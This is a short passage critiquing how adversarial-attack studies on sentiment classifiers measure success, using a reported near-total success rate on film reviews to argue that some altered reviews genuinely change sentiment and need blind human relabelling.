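The reply fails when researchers use a success rate to measure how often a classifier makes mistakes. For example, *LeapAttack* reports near-total success on film reviews, but this rate counts any review whose sentiment really changed as a classifier mistake. To count these reviews, researchers would have to ask people who haven't seen the originals to label the altered versions.
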